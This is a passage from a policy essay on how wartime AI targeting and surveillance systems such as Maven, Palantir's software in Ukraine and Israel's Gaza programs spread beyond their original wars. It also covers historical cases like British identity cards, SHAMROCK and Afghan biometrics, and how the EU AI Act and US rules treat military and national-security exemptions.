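Sharing a platform with allies makes it easier to share the information in it. One feature of the Maven Smart System tracks the rules on which intelligence may go to which foreign partner, processes requests and sends out whatever is releasable. Officers used to do this by hand, and the slow pace unintentionally limited sharing to some extent.

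At home, the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October 2026, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the system now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told Harper's conference audience that the department was "proliferating it out to all the commands, to the National Guard Bureau". The Guard's access is worth watching because its troops also serve inside the United States, in floods and during civil unrest. Nobody has reported that they use Maven there, and a governor might reasonably want it in a flood. According to 3DTested, the software was also used in the 2021 Kabul operation, which was mainly an evacuation.

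None of this broke a rule, because no one ever limited Maven to the war against Islamic State. It isn't obvious that anyone should have. An army that writes good software for one war will want it in the next, and rewriting it each time would make little sense. Congress also votes on the money every year. But a limit might have forced a fresh decision at some point, for instance when the software began to rank weapons, or before its first use against a country with densely populated cities. Officials' decisions have made the platform more permanent. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that it become a program of record, which gives it a formal and lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

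### Palantir in Ukraine

Palantir had also gone to Ukraine, where its chief executive, Alex Karp, met President Zelensky on 2 June 2022. Bergengruen (2024), in *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab*, reports that the company gave Ukraine its software for free, although partner countries later contributed tens of millions of dollars. Karp plainly described a wartime exemption when he said that Palantir could do things on the battlefield there that it could not do in a domestic context.

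The main military tool is MetaConstellation, which combines commercial satellite images (including radar images taken through cloud), thermal pictures, drone footage, reports from people on the ground and classified data, some of it from allies. It gives commanders a nearly live picture of an area, and AI models suggest which enemy positions to attack and how. Karp claims that Palantir's software is "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine", but he has a commercial interest in saying so, and Ukraine also has its own battlefield system, DELTA.

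The Insider's *General AI* also reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, while defence minister, said Palantir's systems helped to plan long-range strikes inside Russia. It is less certain whether Ukraine uses Gotham, Palantir's best-known military platform. A Palantir demonstration video that seems to show a Ukrainian battlefield is weak evidence that it does, as is a pro-war Russian Telegram channel's guess that PRISMA, a program Ukrainian military intelligence uses to route drones around air defences, is built on top of Gotham.

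By early 2024 more than half a dozen Ukrainian agencies were using Palantir's products, many of them for work that has nothing to do with choosing targets:

- Prosecutors use Palantir along with Microsoft's tools to find where war crimes took place, build chronologies and spot links between cases, according to the Blavatnik School of Government.
- The economy ministry uses it to decide which land to clear of mines first, with the aim of bringing 80% of the contaminated land back into use within ten years.
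- The education ministry has maps of schools hit by air-raid alerts or power cuts, with estimates of how long pupils would need to reach a shelter with wi-fi.

Officials also told Bergengruen about projects to resettle displaced people and root out corruption.

The Insider reports that Ukraine's economy and education ministries use Foundry, Palantir's platform for civilian customers, which banks and large companies also run. On that account, the ministries received a different product and the targeting software stayed with the military. The war doesn't explain Palantir's American business, since the company was selling to ICE, the FBI and intelligence agencies long before the invasion.

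The products do share Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, though. Ukraine's Ministry of Economy lists an assistant that runs on it among the terms of its mine-clearance agreement, and CSIS names it as the layer through which the Maven Smart System uses language models. The platform is general-purpose, and there is nothing sinister about using it to clear minefields. But whether "the targeting platform" has spread can depend on which layer one looks at.

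The corruption work has the least to do with the war. Corruption is an ordinary crime, and investigators with software that links people, payments and phone records could keep using it in peacetime. But no public account names the agency, the product or a case, so there is much less evidence than for the use of Clearview in drug investigations.

Outsiders can't tell whether Ukraine has limited any of this in writing, because the terms are mostly secret. One of the joint projects is the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure platform where developers train AI with data from the front. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* points out that the public releases about it don't specify the data rights or the commercial terms. Palantir says its targeting models improve with each strike. If the terms let the company put those improvements into what it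 sells to other armies, its product already draws on Ukraine's war, and if they forbid it, outsiders can't check whether the company complies.

The Dataroom opened in January 2026 with two publicly known limits. Only Ukrainian companies could use it, because the data was sensitive, and the work was confined to stopping Shahed-type drones (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). Fedorov said at the time that he planned to extend it to other areas. By May, more than 100 companies were training over 80 models on it, still for aerial targets.

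The Dataroom may therefore have stayed within its limits, but the same ministry soon offered the wider uses elsewhere. In March it announced that allies could train models on battlefield data. In August it gave Ukrainian companies access to Avengers Labs, a separate platform with about five million labelled frames showing tanks, artillery and individual infantry soldiers. A company that wanted to train a model to find people did not need to challenge the Dataroom's rules, which are untested.

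People are also moving from government to industry. Fedorov sat in on Karp's first meeting with Zelensky, and met Karp again as defence minister in May 2026. He had left the ministry by August. On 1 September he announced his own defence-technology company, with Karp as its first major investor (Murdoch 2026, *Fired Ukraine defense chief Fedorov launches defense-tech company with Palantir CEO backing*). Fedorov knows as much as anyone about which systems worked at the front and which failed. Gonzalez (2026), in *Ukrainian ex-defense minister launches Palantir-backed military tech firm*, expects that the expertise will probably go to American firms and that this may anger Ukraine's European supporters.

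### Israel's programs in Gaza

Israel's army has said little about its targeting programs, and much of what is known comes from officers who would not give their names.

In November 2023 the Israeli army's website described the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, as a system that extracts intelligence automatically and recommends targets to an analyst. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported that it mostly proposes buildings. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that AI had produced 100 targets a day during the Gaza campaign of May 2021, whereas the army had previously found about 50 a year. So Israel was using this kind of system two years before the war in which it became widely known.

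The evidence about Lavender, which proposes people as targets, is weaker. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that the program scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It used surveillance data such as phone contacts and membership of chat groups, and marked up to 37,000 people, by the officers' account. They said the army knew that about one mark in ten was wrong, and that an officer often spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army denied that it uses AI to identify militants. It called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examine each target independently. The six accounts agree in detail, but no one outside the army has been able to inspect the program.

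Sheera Frenkel reported in the New York Times in March 2024 that the Israeli army had begun using facial recognition in Gaza to look for Israeli hostages, and then used it on people passing through checkpoints to find anyone with ties to Hamas. Her sources were mostly unnamed officers and soldiers. One of the people the system reportedly flagged by mistake was the poet Mosab Abu Toha, whom soldiers pulled out of a line at a checkpoint and held for two days. The purpose of the technology had changed within weeks, during a single campaign. The method was older than the campaign. An Amnesty International report published in May 2023 had described face scans of Palestinians at checkpoints in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank.

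The army appears to have published no rule confining any of these systems to Gaza, so, as with Maven, the test cannot be applied. It owns the Gospel and Lavender and needs no supplier's consent to use them against another enemy. The outside pressure has come from companies, as when Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025.

### What the makers sell elsewhere

The face-recognition software in Gaza came partly from Corsight, a company in Tel Aviv whose products are on general sale. Essex Police in Britain also use Corsight's software, in the live facial recognition vans they began sending out in 2024. The vans' cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people.

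This is probably the same product, or a close relative of it, and critics object to a British force buying from a company with that record. Their objection to the seller is reasonable, but the purchase does not show that anything spread from Gaza to Essex. Corsight was selling face recognition before October 2023, and a police force could have bought it had there been no war. It would be a case of spread if Corsight had improved its software with faces from the checkpoints, but there is no public evidence either way. According to Frenkel's sources, the army found that Corsight struggled with grainy footage and half-hidden faces, so it also brought a civilian product into the war: Google Photos, the free app people use to sort family pictures.

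Israeli arms makers have long advertised their goods as "battle-tested". The defence ministry reported exports of $14.8 billion for 2024, a record at the time and up from about $13 billion the year before. Israel Katz, the defence minister, credited the army's successes against Hamas, Hezbollah and Iran. The fighting may well have helped sales, but European governments were also rearming against Russia and would have bought more anyway. The total is a poor guide to the spread of targeting software, because almost half of it came from missiles, rockets and air defences, and selling those does not transfer the programs that chose targets in Gaza.

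## What became of wartime surveillance systems once the war was over?

Russia's war in Ukraine is still going on, and the American campaign against Iran is less than a year old, so nobody knows how their software will be used in ten years. Wars that ended long ago have a fuller record. Their surveillance systems were simpler, and one used only paper, but when the fighting stopped, officials faced the same choice between giving up a useful tool and finding another reason to keep it.

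### Britain's identity cards

Britain issued identity cards in both world wars. Agar, in *Identity cards in Britain*, calls the first attempt a failure. In July 1915 the government set up a national register because ministers arguing about conscription wanted to know how many men were left to call up. Once they had the figure, 1,413,900 for England and Wales, they lost interest, and people left their cards at the backs of drawers. The Act behind the register was to last for the war "and no longer", and it lapsed when the war officially ended in August 1921, according to a peer in a 1951 parliamentary debate (Hansard). This did not test the time limit, because by then no one in government seems to have wanted the register.

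Sylvanus Vivian, the civil servant who designed the second register, had watched the first one fail. He concluded that a card people disliked needed "parasitic vitality", meaning it had to be attached to something they could not do without. He chose food, and from 1939 people had to show their identity card to renew their ration book, so they looked after it. The link worked very well and also made the card harder to abolish.

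The UK Parliament's *National Registration Act, 1939* (1939) set limits on the wartime register. The register recorded seven things about each person, including age, occupation, address and marital status. Registration staff could go to prison for up to two years for passing the information on, but not for disclosing it to anyone the minister or the Registrar-General had authorised. Any constable in uniform could demand to see a person's identity card, for any reason. The Act would expire only when the King, acting on ministers' advice, declared that the emergency that caused it had ended.

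The government had given three purposes for the register: national service, national security and rationing. Eleven years later, Agar found, 39 government agencies were using the records. People needed their cards to collect parcels and open savings accounts. Officials were supposed to release personal details only in exceptional cases involving serious crime or national security, but they often agreed to requests about lesser matters. The limit to three purposes failed as small, convenient uses were added, much as Clearview spread through Ukrainian agencies.

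Police also routinely asked every motorist they stopped for an identity card. In 1950 a constable named Muckle stopped Clarence Willcock for speeding and asked for his. Willcock refused, and argued in court that the emergency was over. The magistrates convicted him but imposed no punishment, and he appealed. The summary of *Clarence Henry Willcock v Muckle* records that a court of seven judges heard the case in June 1951 and decided against him. Although the war had ended, no order had ended the Act, so it was still in force.

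The judges still criticised the police. Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, called it "wholly unreasonable" to demand cards from everybody, and said that using wartime Acts in this way turned law-abiding people into lawbreakers. Another judge, Patrick Devlin, worried that the continuing emergency would look like "a sort of statutory fiction". Six days after the judgment, a Home Office minister told the Commons that London's police would demand cards only when absolutely necessary, for instance from a suspected deserter or someone suspected of a serious crime (Hansard, 1951). Willcock lost his case but got most of what he wanted from the police. Nobody measured whether constables obeyed the order, but the change is a rare example of officials narrowing a wartime power because of criticism that did not bind them.

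The cards survived for another eight months. In July 1951 the Marquess of Reading, a Conservative peer, asked the House of Lords to call for their end. He pointed out that another emergency Act of 1939, with an identical expiry clause, had lapsed the previous October. Ministers had in effect declared the emergency over for one law but not the other. He argued that if they wanted the register for new purposes, they should ask Parliament for it.

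Lord Shepherd defended the cards for the Labour government, and parts of the defence were strong. Britain was rearming against the Soviet Union and still had conscription. The register had helped the army find about 10,000 men who had not answered their call-up, and it would take a year to rebuild if it lapsed. It also stopped doctors from collecting fees twice for the same patient. But these arguments relied on a new emergency and on a health service that had not existed in 1939. The Lords passed Reading's motion, which the government was free to ignore.

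Labour lost the general election that October. On 21 February 1952 the Conservative health minister, Harry Crookshank, announced that people no longer had to carry a card, and estimated that this would save 1,500 staff and £500,000 (Hansard, 1952). To explain the abolition, Agar stresses the judges' criticism and the gradual end of rationing. He doubts that the end of rationing would have been enough on its own, because the health service was ready to replace it as the system that used the card. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, points to public unease about using the cards for general law enforcement.

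The change of government probably mattered most. Labour ministers had kept the register despite criticism from judges, a lost vote in the Lords and their own civil servants' estimate that it cost £800,000 a year and saved between £522,000 and £722,000. They kept it partly because they would have had to pay to rebuild it if there were another war.

Much of the system behind the identity card outlasted the card itself. Crookshank kept the registration numbers for the health service, and the wartime register became the NHS Central Register, as a health minister explained in Hansard (2001). Patients kept using their identity card numbers until the NHS introduced new ones in 1996. This use was harmless and saved a lot of paperwork, but it also shows that abolishing the duty to carry a card was much easier than disposing of the data.

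### Telegrams after the censors left

American officials openly read overseas telegrams during the Second World War. Congress authorised censorship in December 1941, and the president set up an Office of Censorship the next day, according to the National Archives' *Holocaust-Era Assets*. The office's director could censor international communications in "his absolute discretion". The censors passed copies of foreign messages to military intelligence.

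This broad power ended quickly. Timaru Herald's *News Censorship* (1945), a wire report in a New Zealand paper, reports that all censorship of international communications ended on 15 August 1945, the day after Japan's surrender became public. In *Termination of the Office of Censorship*, Truman (1945) ordered the office to close that November and arranged for the disposal of its records. Congress repealed the censorship power itself in July 1947 (U.S. Code, 2011, note).

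Three days after censorship ended, the army sent two men to New York to regain access to telegrams. The Church Committee, a Senate committee that investigated American intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, describes their visit in *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*. An official at the telegraph company ITT refused outright. The men then went to Western Union, where a vice president agreed to cooperate unless the attorney general ruled the plan illegal. They returned to ITT and suggested to a vice president that his company would not want to be the only one that refused. ITT agreed on a similar condition, and a third company, RCA, soon followed. The companies' lawyers all advised against it because federal law barred telegraph companies from disclosing messages.

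The army, and from 1952 the National Security Agency (NSA), received copies of overseas telegrams for the next thirty years under a programme called SHAMROCK. Its original targets were the telegrams of foreign governments, especially encrypted ones. At first there was so much paper tape and microfilm that the agency could hardly have searched it by content. In the early 1960s RCA began storing its traffic on magnetic tape, and ITT followed. NSA could then sort messages by computer against lists of names.

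By then, other agencies were sending NSA the names of Americans. The lists grew in 1967 to cover people active in the civil rights and anti-war movements, because officials wanted to know whether foreigners were behind the protests. In the programme's last years, analysts read about 150,000 telegrams a month. The companies had agreed to help with foreign messages. They apparently never learned that the agency was also picking out their own customers' messages, and nobody at the companies could remember asking. The programme had widened because the companies changed how they stored their records, without a new decision by anyone who had approved it.

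Wartime censorship ended but SHAMROCK continued, although both gave military intelligence much the same telegrams. Censorship burdened newspapers and anyone who wrote abroad, so there was pressure to end it. It also had a director and a statute, so a president and Congress could end it through ordinary procedures. SHAMROCK had no law to repeal and no budget line for a senator to question. Only two or three people at each company knew about it, and no company could later find a written agreement.

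The defence secretary, James Forrestal, tried to give the programme a legal basis in 1948. A Senate committee approved a bill that would have let agencies obtain foreign governments' messages, but the vote was not unanimous. Forrestal's representative told the chairman that the department did not want the matter discussed on the Senate floor, and the bill went no further. The programme continued anyway. The companies asked the government for new assurances in 1949 and, as far as the committee could discover, did not ask again.

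Western Union's international business shows that a company could have stopped cooperating at any time. A manager there found NSA's microfilm machine in the transmission room and asked who owned it. The courier said he was from the Department of Defense and did not know the basis for the arrangement. It continued until 1972, when company officials rediscovered and halted it. NSA does not seem to have resisted.

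The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, ended what remained of SHAMROCK on 15 May 1975. NSA said that the telegrams were no longer much use and that the risk of exposure had grown. That risk was real, since the committee received its first documents hinting at the programme that same month. The committee thought that taking Americans' telegrams without a warrant appeared to violate the Constitution. No court ever considered the question, because the people whose telegrams were taken did not know about it.

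Surveillance therefore continued through another channel after censorship ended. The legal limit returned in August 1945, but within weeks the army got around it by asking the companies privately.

### Fingerprints from Iraq and Afghanistan

American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. In 2004 the Pentagon created a central database for them, the Automated Biometric Identification System, which covered people who might be a security risk and people who worked with the Americans. The U.S. Army's *Biometric assignment in Iraq results in dramatic job focus for major* reports that more than 2.5 million Iraqis were on file after several years of collection, and credits biometrics with the capture of over 400 "high-value individuals" in Iraq and Afghanistan in 2008.

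The aim in Afghanistan became much wider. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* (2022) quotes an American military guide under which soldiers were to enrol everyone living in their area and note their tribe and work. By 2020, according to a book by the journalist Annie Jacobsen, the Pentagon aimed to cover 80% of the population. The biometric database held records on at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan.

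When American troops left Iraq in December 2011, the military kept the Iraqi records. Nextgov's *U.S. holds on to biometrics database of 3 million Iraqis* (2011) reports that Central Command confirmed they would remain American property. There was a good reason not to leave them behind. According to EPIC's *US to Retain Biometric Database on Iraqis* (2011), a notice from an American privacy group, the data included religious affiliation, and a Pentagon advisory board had warned that it could "become a hit list" in the wrong hands. Iraq had recently been through a sectarian civil war. British civil servants had considered the same danger when they reviewed the identity card, and one was reassured that nobody could use the register to pick out Jews or Catholic priests, because it did not record religion.

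Deleting the Iraqi records would have removed the danger, but the army would have lost its ability to recognise a known bomb-maker at a border or in the next war. Unsurprisingly, commanders chose to keep that ability.

The records were kept after both wars ended. U.S. Army's *Engineers Choose Incremental Approach Over 'Big Bang'* reports that the army moved the database to the cloud, where it serves "a broad range of customers". Users of military biometrics include border and police agencies. The FBI helped build a similar system for the Afghan government, which checked recruits against the FBI's own prison enrolments from Kabul, Herat and Kandahar. During the 2021 evacuation, collecting biometrics became part of immigration screening. Pentagon staff enrolled about two-thirds of the Afghans at overseas staging bases at the request of other federal agencies, according to the DoD Inspector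 General (2023). The army was also testing a successor to its wartime collection kit, which Biometric Update's *Pentagon investing in real time biometric infrastructure across combatant commands* describes as part of a plan for American commands generally.

In 2021 the Taliban captured some of the handheld scanners, called HIIDE, that soldiers had used. Two American servicemen told Human Rights Watch that each device could store several thousand profiles, including which American agency a person worked for. A former Afghan commander said that the Taliban detained him for 12 days that November and scanned his eyes with one. They told him they would kill him if it showed that he had been in the military, but it found no match.

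Sources disagree about how much more data the Taliban got. Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan's highly detailed biometric databases* reports that the Afghan army and police pay system held about half a million records, each with at least 40 fields, and that nobody deleted anything from it. One former official said that the Taliban had access to it. A former government adviser said that staff lost access a week before Kabul fell and believed the Americans had removed the servers. The judges Human Rights Watch interviewed were convinced that the Taliban had the Supreme Court's payroll data, because fighters looking for one of them had gone to her mother's house, an address she thought appeared only in that data.

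No known rule required the data to be deleted when either war ended. Afghanistan had no data protection law. Two American documents from 2011 on Afghan biometrics contain no instructions for protecting the data if a device was lost, according to Biometric Update's *The latest lesson on biometric data privacy could cost people's lives*. The most effective protection seems to have been Afghans' own lies about their jobs. Five of the judges had hidden their profession when they registered for the national identity card, and a senior officer had called himself a farmer, because they expected the Taliban to see the records one day.

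There is little basis for judging whether a limit held here, because the original purpose was broad and no one set an end date or promised to delete anything. An Iraqi who objects has almost no way to challenge this in an American court, since the main federal privacy law covers only citizens and permanent residents.

### Planes over Baltimore

Aerial surveillance cameras used in Iraq were later flown over an American city, which led to a lawsuit. In the 2000s Ross McNutt, an Air Force engineer, helped develop Angel Fire, a system that photographed a city-sized area of Iraq about once a second. After a roadside bomb, analysts could run the pictures backwards to see where the people who planted it had come from. McNutt then founded a company in Ohio, Persistent Surveillance Systems, to sell the same method to police.

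The company flew over Baltimore for the city's police in 2016, with money from private donors. The public found out only in August, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported it, and the flights ended. In 2020 the police tried again, openly and with a vote of the city's spending board. For six months, planes photographed about 90% of the city in daylight. Each person appeared as a dot of about one pixel. Analysts could follow a dot from a shooting to a front door, then use street cameras and number-plate readers to identify the person. The police limited its use to murders, shootings, armed robberies and carjackings, and the company was to keep the images for 45 days unless a case needed them.

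The planes flew for six months in the first year of the pandemic, and their cameras could not work at night, so the trial was a poor test of whether they helped to solve murders. Brandon Scott, who had voted against the flights, became mayor in December 2020, and the city cancelled the contract two months later, before anyone had settled the question. The company deleted most of its images but kept 14.2% of them, which related to about 200 investigations.

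Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle, a local campaign group, and two residents had sued before the first flight. They lost before a trial judge and then a panel of three appeal judges. In June 2021 the full federal appeals court for the region, closely divided, ruled for them in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*. American courts had long let police look down from aircraft without a warrant. The majority thought the Baltimore flights were different because weeks of stored images let police work out where people had been, and from that a good deal about their lives. It therefore held that using the images was a search that required a warrant. The dissenting judges objected that the court was taking away a tool that elected officials had chosen to try in a city with one of the worst murder rates in the country.

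The city argued that the case was moot because the flights had stopped. The court disagreed, since the police could still use the images they had kept. The police defended their right to those images, but the court barred their use without a warrant. The ruling has not been tested in Baltimore as a limit on flying, because voters and a new mayor had already ended the flights. It is binding in only five states, and its reasoning probably would not cover a plane that watched one crowd for one afternoon.

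US Customs and Border Protection has flown unarmed Predator drones, an aircraft made famous by war, along the Mexican border since 2005. On 29 May 2020 one of them circled over Minneapolis during protests over the police killing of George Floyd. The New York Times later found that the Department of Homeland Security had used drones, planes and helicopters over protests in 15 cities that summer, and counted at least 270 hours of footage. In June 2025 Customs and Border Protection confirmed that its Predators were flying over Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. It said the drones were supporting other federal agencies and were not there to watch lawful protest. The drones reached the cities because one agency lent them to others, and no rule restricted them to the border.

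### Why some systems ended

| System | Known to the public at the time? | Basis in law | Data afterwards | Court case | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British identity cards | Yes | Act that ministers could end | Became the health service's register | Willcock appealed against his conviction and lost | Purposes and expiry failed |
| American wartime censorship | Yes | Act, repealed in 1947 | Sent for disposal | None needed to end it | Use moved to SHAMROCK |
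| SHAMROCK | No | None; a bill failed in 1948 | No full public account | None possible while secret | Disclosure law failed |
| Iraqi and Afghan biometrics | Partly | No deletion rule known | Kept; the Taliban captured some | None on record | None on keeping the data |
| Baltimore planes, 2020 | Yes | City contract | Mostly deleted | Residents won | Held for the stored images |

Whether the public knew about a system distinguishes these cases better than whether a law authorized it. People who knew about a system could complain and vote, and the residents of Baltimore could persuade a court that the planes photographed them whenever they went out. They could not have done so in early 2016, when the same company was flying over the city in secret. Having a statute both helped and hindered opponents. It gave Reading something to attack in the Lords, but it also gave PC Muckle the legal power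 to demand a card five years after the war, and it was the reason Willcock lost.

Publicity was less effective at getting the data deleted. The public campaign against identity cards ended the cards but not the register, and warnings about the Iraqi database did not persuade the army to delete it. Most of the Baltimore images were deleted, but the police there had agreed on a deletion period before the first flight.

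## Do AI laws say where the war exemption ends?

No known rule required the American army to delete its Iraqi and Afghan fingerprint records when those wars ended. The EU's AI Act doesn't require deletion either, but it does apply when somebody puts a military system to civilian use.

### What the EU leaves out

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, which the Council of the EU adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems from the Act only "where and in so far" as people sell, supply or use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) conclude that the exemption depends on the purpose, not on who the user is. The Act therefore applies to a soldier who runs an AI search to help the police find a burglar.

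Recital 24 works through the mixed cases:

- If a company sells a system only for military use and someone later uses it for policing, even temporarily, the Act covers the policing.
- If a company sells a system for both purposes, it has to make the system comply with the Act. The army's own use of it stays outside.
- If a company sells a system to the police and the army then takes it up, the army's use is outside the Act.

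The words "in so far" make the exemption depend on each use of a system, so one police search does not bring the army's searches under the Act. The word "exclusively" only stops the police, or a company selling to them, from claiming the exemption on the basis of the system's military origin.

A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it cannot create a duty by itself. The wording of Article 2(3) probably leads to the same results as the recital, but only the recital assigns responsibility for compliance to whoever puts the system to its new use.

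The article's exemption also covers systems that nobody has put on the EU market. If a defence ministry sends photographs to an American face-search company and uses the names it gets back, the Act doesn't apply. The Act does apply if the police use those names, because it extends to foreign companies whose output is used in the EU.

### A face-search tool changes hands

Suppose that in 2026 the army of an EU country buys a face-search tool, sold only for military use, to identify enemy soldiers. The EU AI Act does not apply, so neither the army nor the maker has any duties under it.

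In the spring of 2027 the army lends the tool to a regional police force for three months to identify burglars from security-camera pictures. The Act covers the police searches from the start, and the Commission says the police must check that the system complies before they use it. The Act still does not cover the army's own searches.

It is harder to say who has to do the work. The police force is plainly the "deployer", the body that uses the system under its own authority, so it has duties about how it uses the system. The heavier duties, such as managing risks and writing the technical documentation, belong to the "provider", normally the maker. But this maker sold a military product and has done nothing wrong. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes "high-risk", the Act's category for sensitive uses, takes on the provider's duties. The police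 force therefore probably becomes the provider of software it did not write, and it may have no right to see the maker's files.

Lawyers for the police could dispute this by arguing that the tool's purpose was always to match faces and that only the faces have changed. If the army had the tool built to order under its own name, the lawyers could also argue that the army is the provider, since it supplied the tool for its first civilian use. No court seems to have had to choose between these answers.

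When the police keep a tool that the army no longer needs, almost nothing changes legally, because recital 24 of the EU AI Act treats temporary and permanent use alike. This is better drafted than a licence that runs "until the ceasefire", since nobody has to decide whether the war is over or who owns the tool.

The police might then connect the tool to street cameras and search for faces live. Article 5 bans this except to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must also allow it, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, though in urgent cases the police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the results.

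The same article bans AI systems that build face databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet. A company that builds its database as Clearview does could not lawfully do so for European police, but a police force that only searches a finished database might argue that the ban applies only to the builder.

### When the duties begin

The original Act would have applied most high-risk duties from August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets the new dates.

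| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on indiscriminate face scraping; limits on live face recognition by police | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk duties for sensitive uses, including remote face identification | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties, for systems already on the market or in service by then | When the design changes significantly |
| The same duties, for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

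In the example, the police borrow the tool in 2027, before the high-risk duties begin. The Act covers them but imposes few duties on them yet. If they keep the tool and don't change its design much, they may have until August 2030 to comply with the high-risk duties, more than three years after their first search. Data-protection law applies to them throughout, since the AI Act leaves it in place.

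If the police first received the tool in 2028, they would seem to have to comply at once. But they could claim that it counts as an older system because it has been in service since the army bought it in 2026. The Act doesn't settle whether a system can count as in service from a purchase that the Act excluded. Even if it can, the argument could delay compliance only until the 2030 deadline.

### Why national security is the weak edge

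Most European countries keep their armies and police apart, so it is usually clear when police start using a military tool. It is less clear with national security tools, because police officers often do national security work. Ireland's national police force, the Garda, is also the country's main security service, so an officer could run the same search on the same suspect for national security or for ordinary policing.

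The Commission relies on a definition from the EU's Court of Justice. National security concerns activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures, "such as terrorist activities", and does not include road safety or the running of the courts. This definition excludes burglary, but it doesn't separate police work from national security work in terrorism cases, because preventing terrorism is also one of the reasons for which police may use live face recognition under Article 5. A judge has to approve a live search if a detective describes it as preventing a terrorist attack, but the Act requires nothing if the detective's superiors describe the same search as national security work. The people who want to run the search choose the label, and the spyware cases showed how broadly the word "terrorist" can be applied.

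A government whose police used one tool for both purposes could also rely on another sentence of Article 2(3), which provides that the Act shall not "in any event" affect member states' powers over national security, whichever body they entrust with the work. That sentence doesn't include the word "exclusively".

In answer, the Commission cites EU court rulings that a government cannot escape EU law merely by stating that a measure protects national security. Verfassungsblog suggests that a future ruling could bring the Act's exclusion into line with those cases. But someone would first have to bring a case, and people seldom learn that a security service has searched for their faces.

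Governments had serious reasons for wanting a broad exclusion. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so a narrower exclusion might have exceeded the EU's powers. Recital 24 also states that international law is the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. In practice, an intelligence agency can hardly file documents about its tools with a product-safety regulator, and an army may lose people while it waits for an assessor's approval in wartime.

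Critics accept some of this but object to excluding a whole field of work from the Act. During the negotiations, European digital-rights groups wanted governments to justify each national security exemption case by case. *Automating Authority*, a report by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, warns that the EU is building infrastructure for police and border AI "away from the public eye". The Act does not require governments to record each claim of national security and show it to a judge with security clearance, though such a duty would address much of their worry about secrecy. It provides for yearly reviews of the banned practices and the high-risk list, but review of the exclusion is left to the general review, due in 2029.

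These rules are untested. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, and no court seems to have ruled on Article 2(3). The bans have applied since February 2025, but no enforcement action had been announced after a year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty binds only states that ratify it, and it excludes national defence entirely. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that they still respect international law, including human rights, and their own democratic institutions.

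The treaty would therefore not cover the army's purchase in the example. It would cover the police loan, since the official commentary keeps ordinary policing within scope unless national security is at stake. But the treaty has no equivalent of recital 24. It places its duties on the state, which decides how to carry them out and how to deal with private companies, so a police force could not learn from the treaty whether it or the maker was responsible. The treaty also relies on human-rights obligations to limit national security work, and a state at war can suspend some of those obligations, as Ukraine did in 2022. The treaty, too, is untested as a limit on wartime exemptions.

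### American rules

The United States has no general AI statute comparable to the EU's, so the limits come mostly from the executive branch's own instructions. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum, M-25-21, that requires federal agencies to have testing, impact assessments and human oversight for "high-impact" uses of AI, which include much police use of face recognition. The memorandum doesn't cover AI used as part of a national security system. Federal law defines these systems mainly by what they do, such as intelligence work, commanding forces, or tasks critical to a military mission, and excludes routine business software such as payroll.

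If the American army lent its face-search tool to a federal police agency for ordinary investigations, the memorandum should apply, and the agency would be responsible. But the agency's own chief AI officer can waive the safeguards. If the army lent the tool to a city's police, the memorandum wouldn't apply, because it binds only federal agencies. Any limit would have to come from the Constitution or from state or local law, such as city bans on facial recognition. Police have gotten around some of those bans by asking other forces to run searches.

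In October 2024, President Joe Biden issued a separate framework for national security AI systems. It barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. The framework therefore limited the purposes for which agencies could use exempt systems, while the EU's Act has no such limit. In January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the executive order that had led to the framework and ordered a review of what agencies had done under that order. A president can drop or rewrite such a framework without Congress's approval.

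The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders use "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. It covers how a weapon works and who approves it, but doesn't limit a system to one enemy or war. It would not have restricted Project Maven to the campaign against Islamic State.

### Clearview in the British courts

The closest thing to a court test of a security exclusion comes from data-protection law, where Clearview claimed that it shares the exemption of the foreign police and security agencies it serves.

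In May 2022 Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7,552,800 and issued an enforcement notice over the faces of British residents in its database. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025) records that British clients had run 721 searches during a trial of the company's service that ended in March 2020. By the time of the fine, Clearview's customers were in the United States, Panama, Brazil, Mexico and other foreign countries. Clearview argued that the regulator had no power over it.

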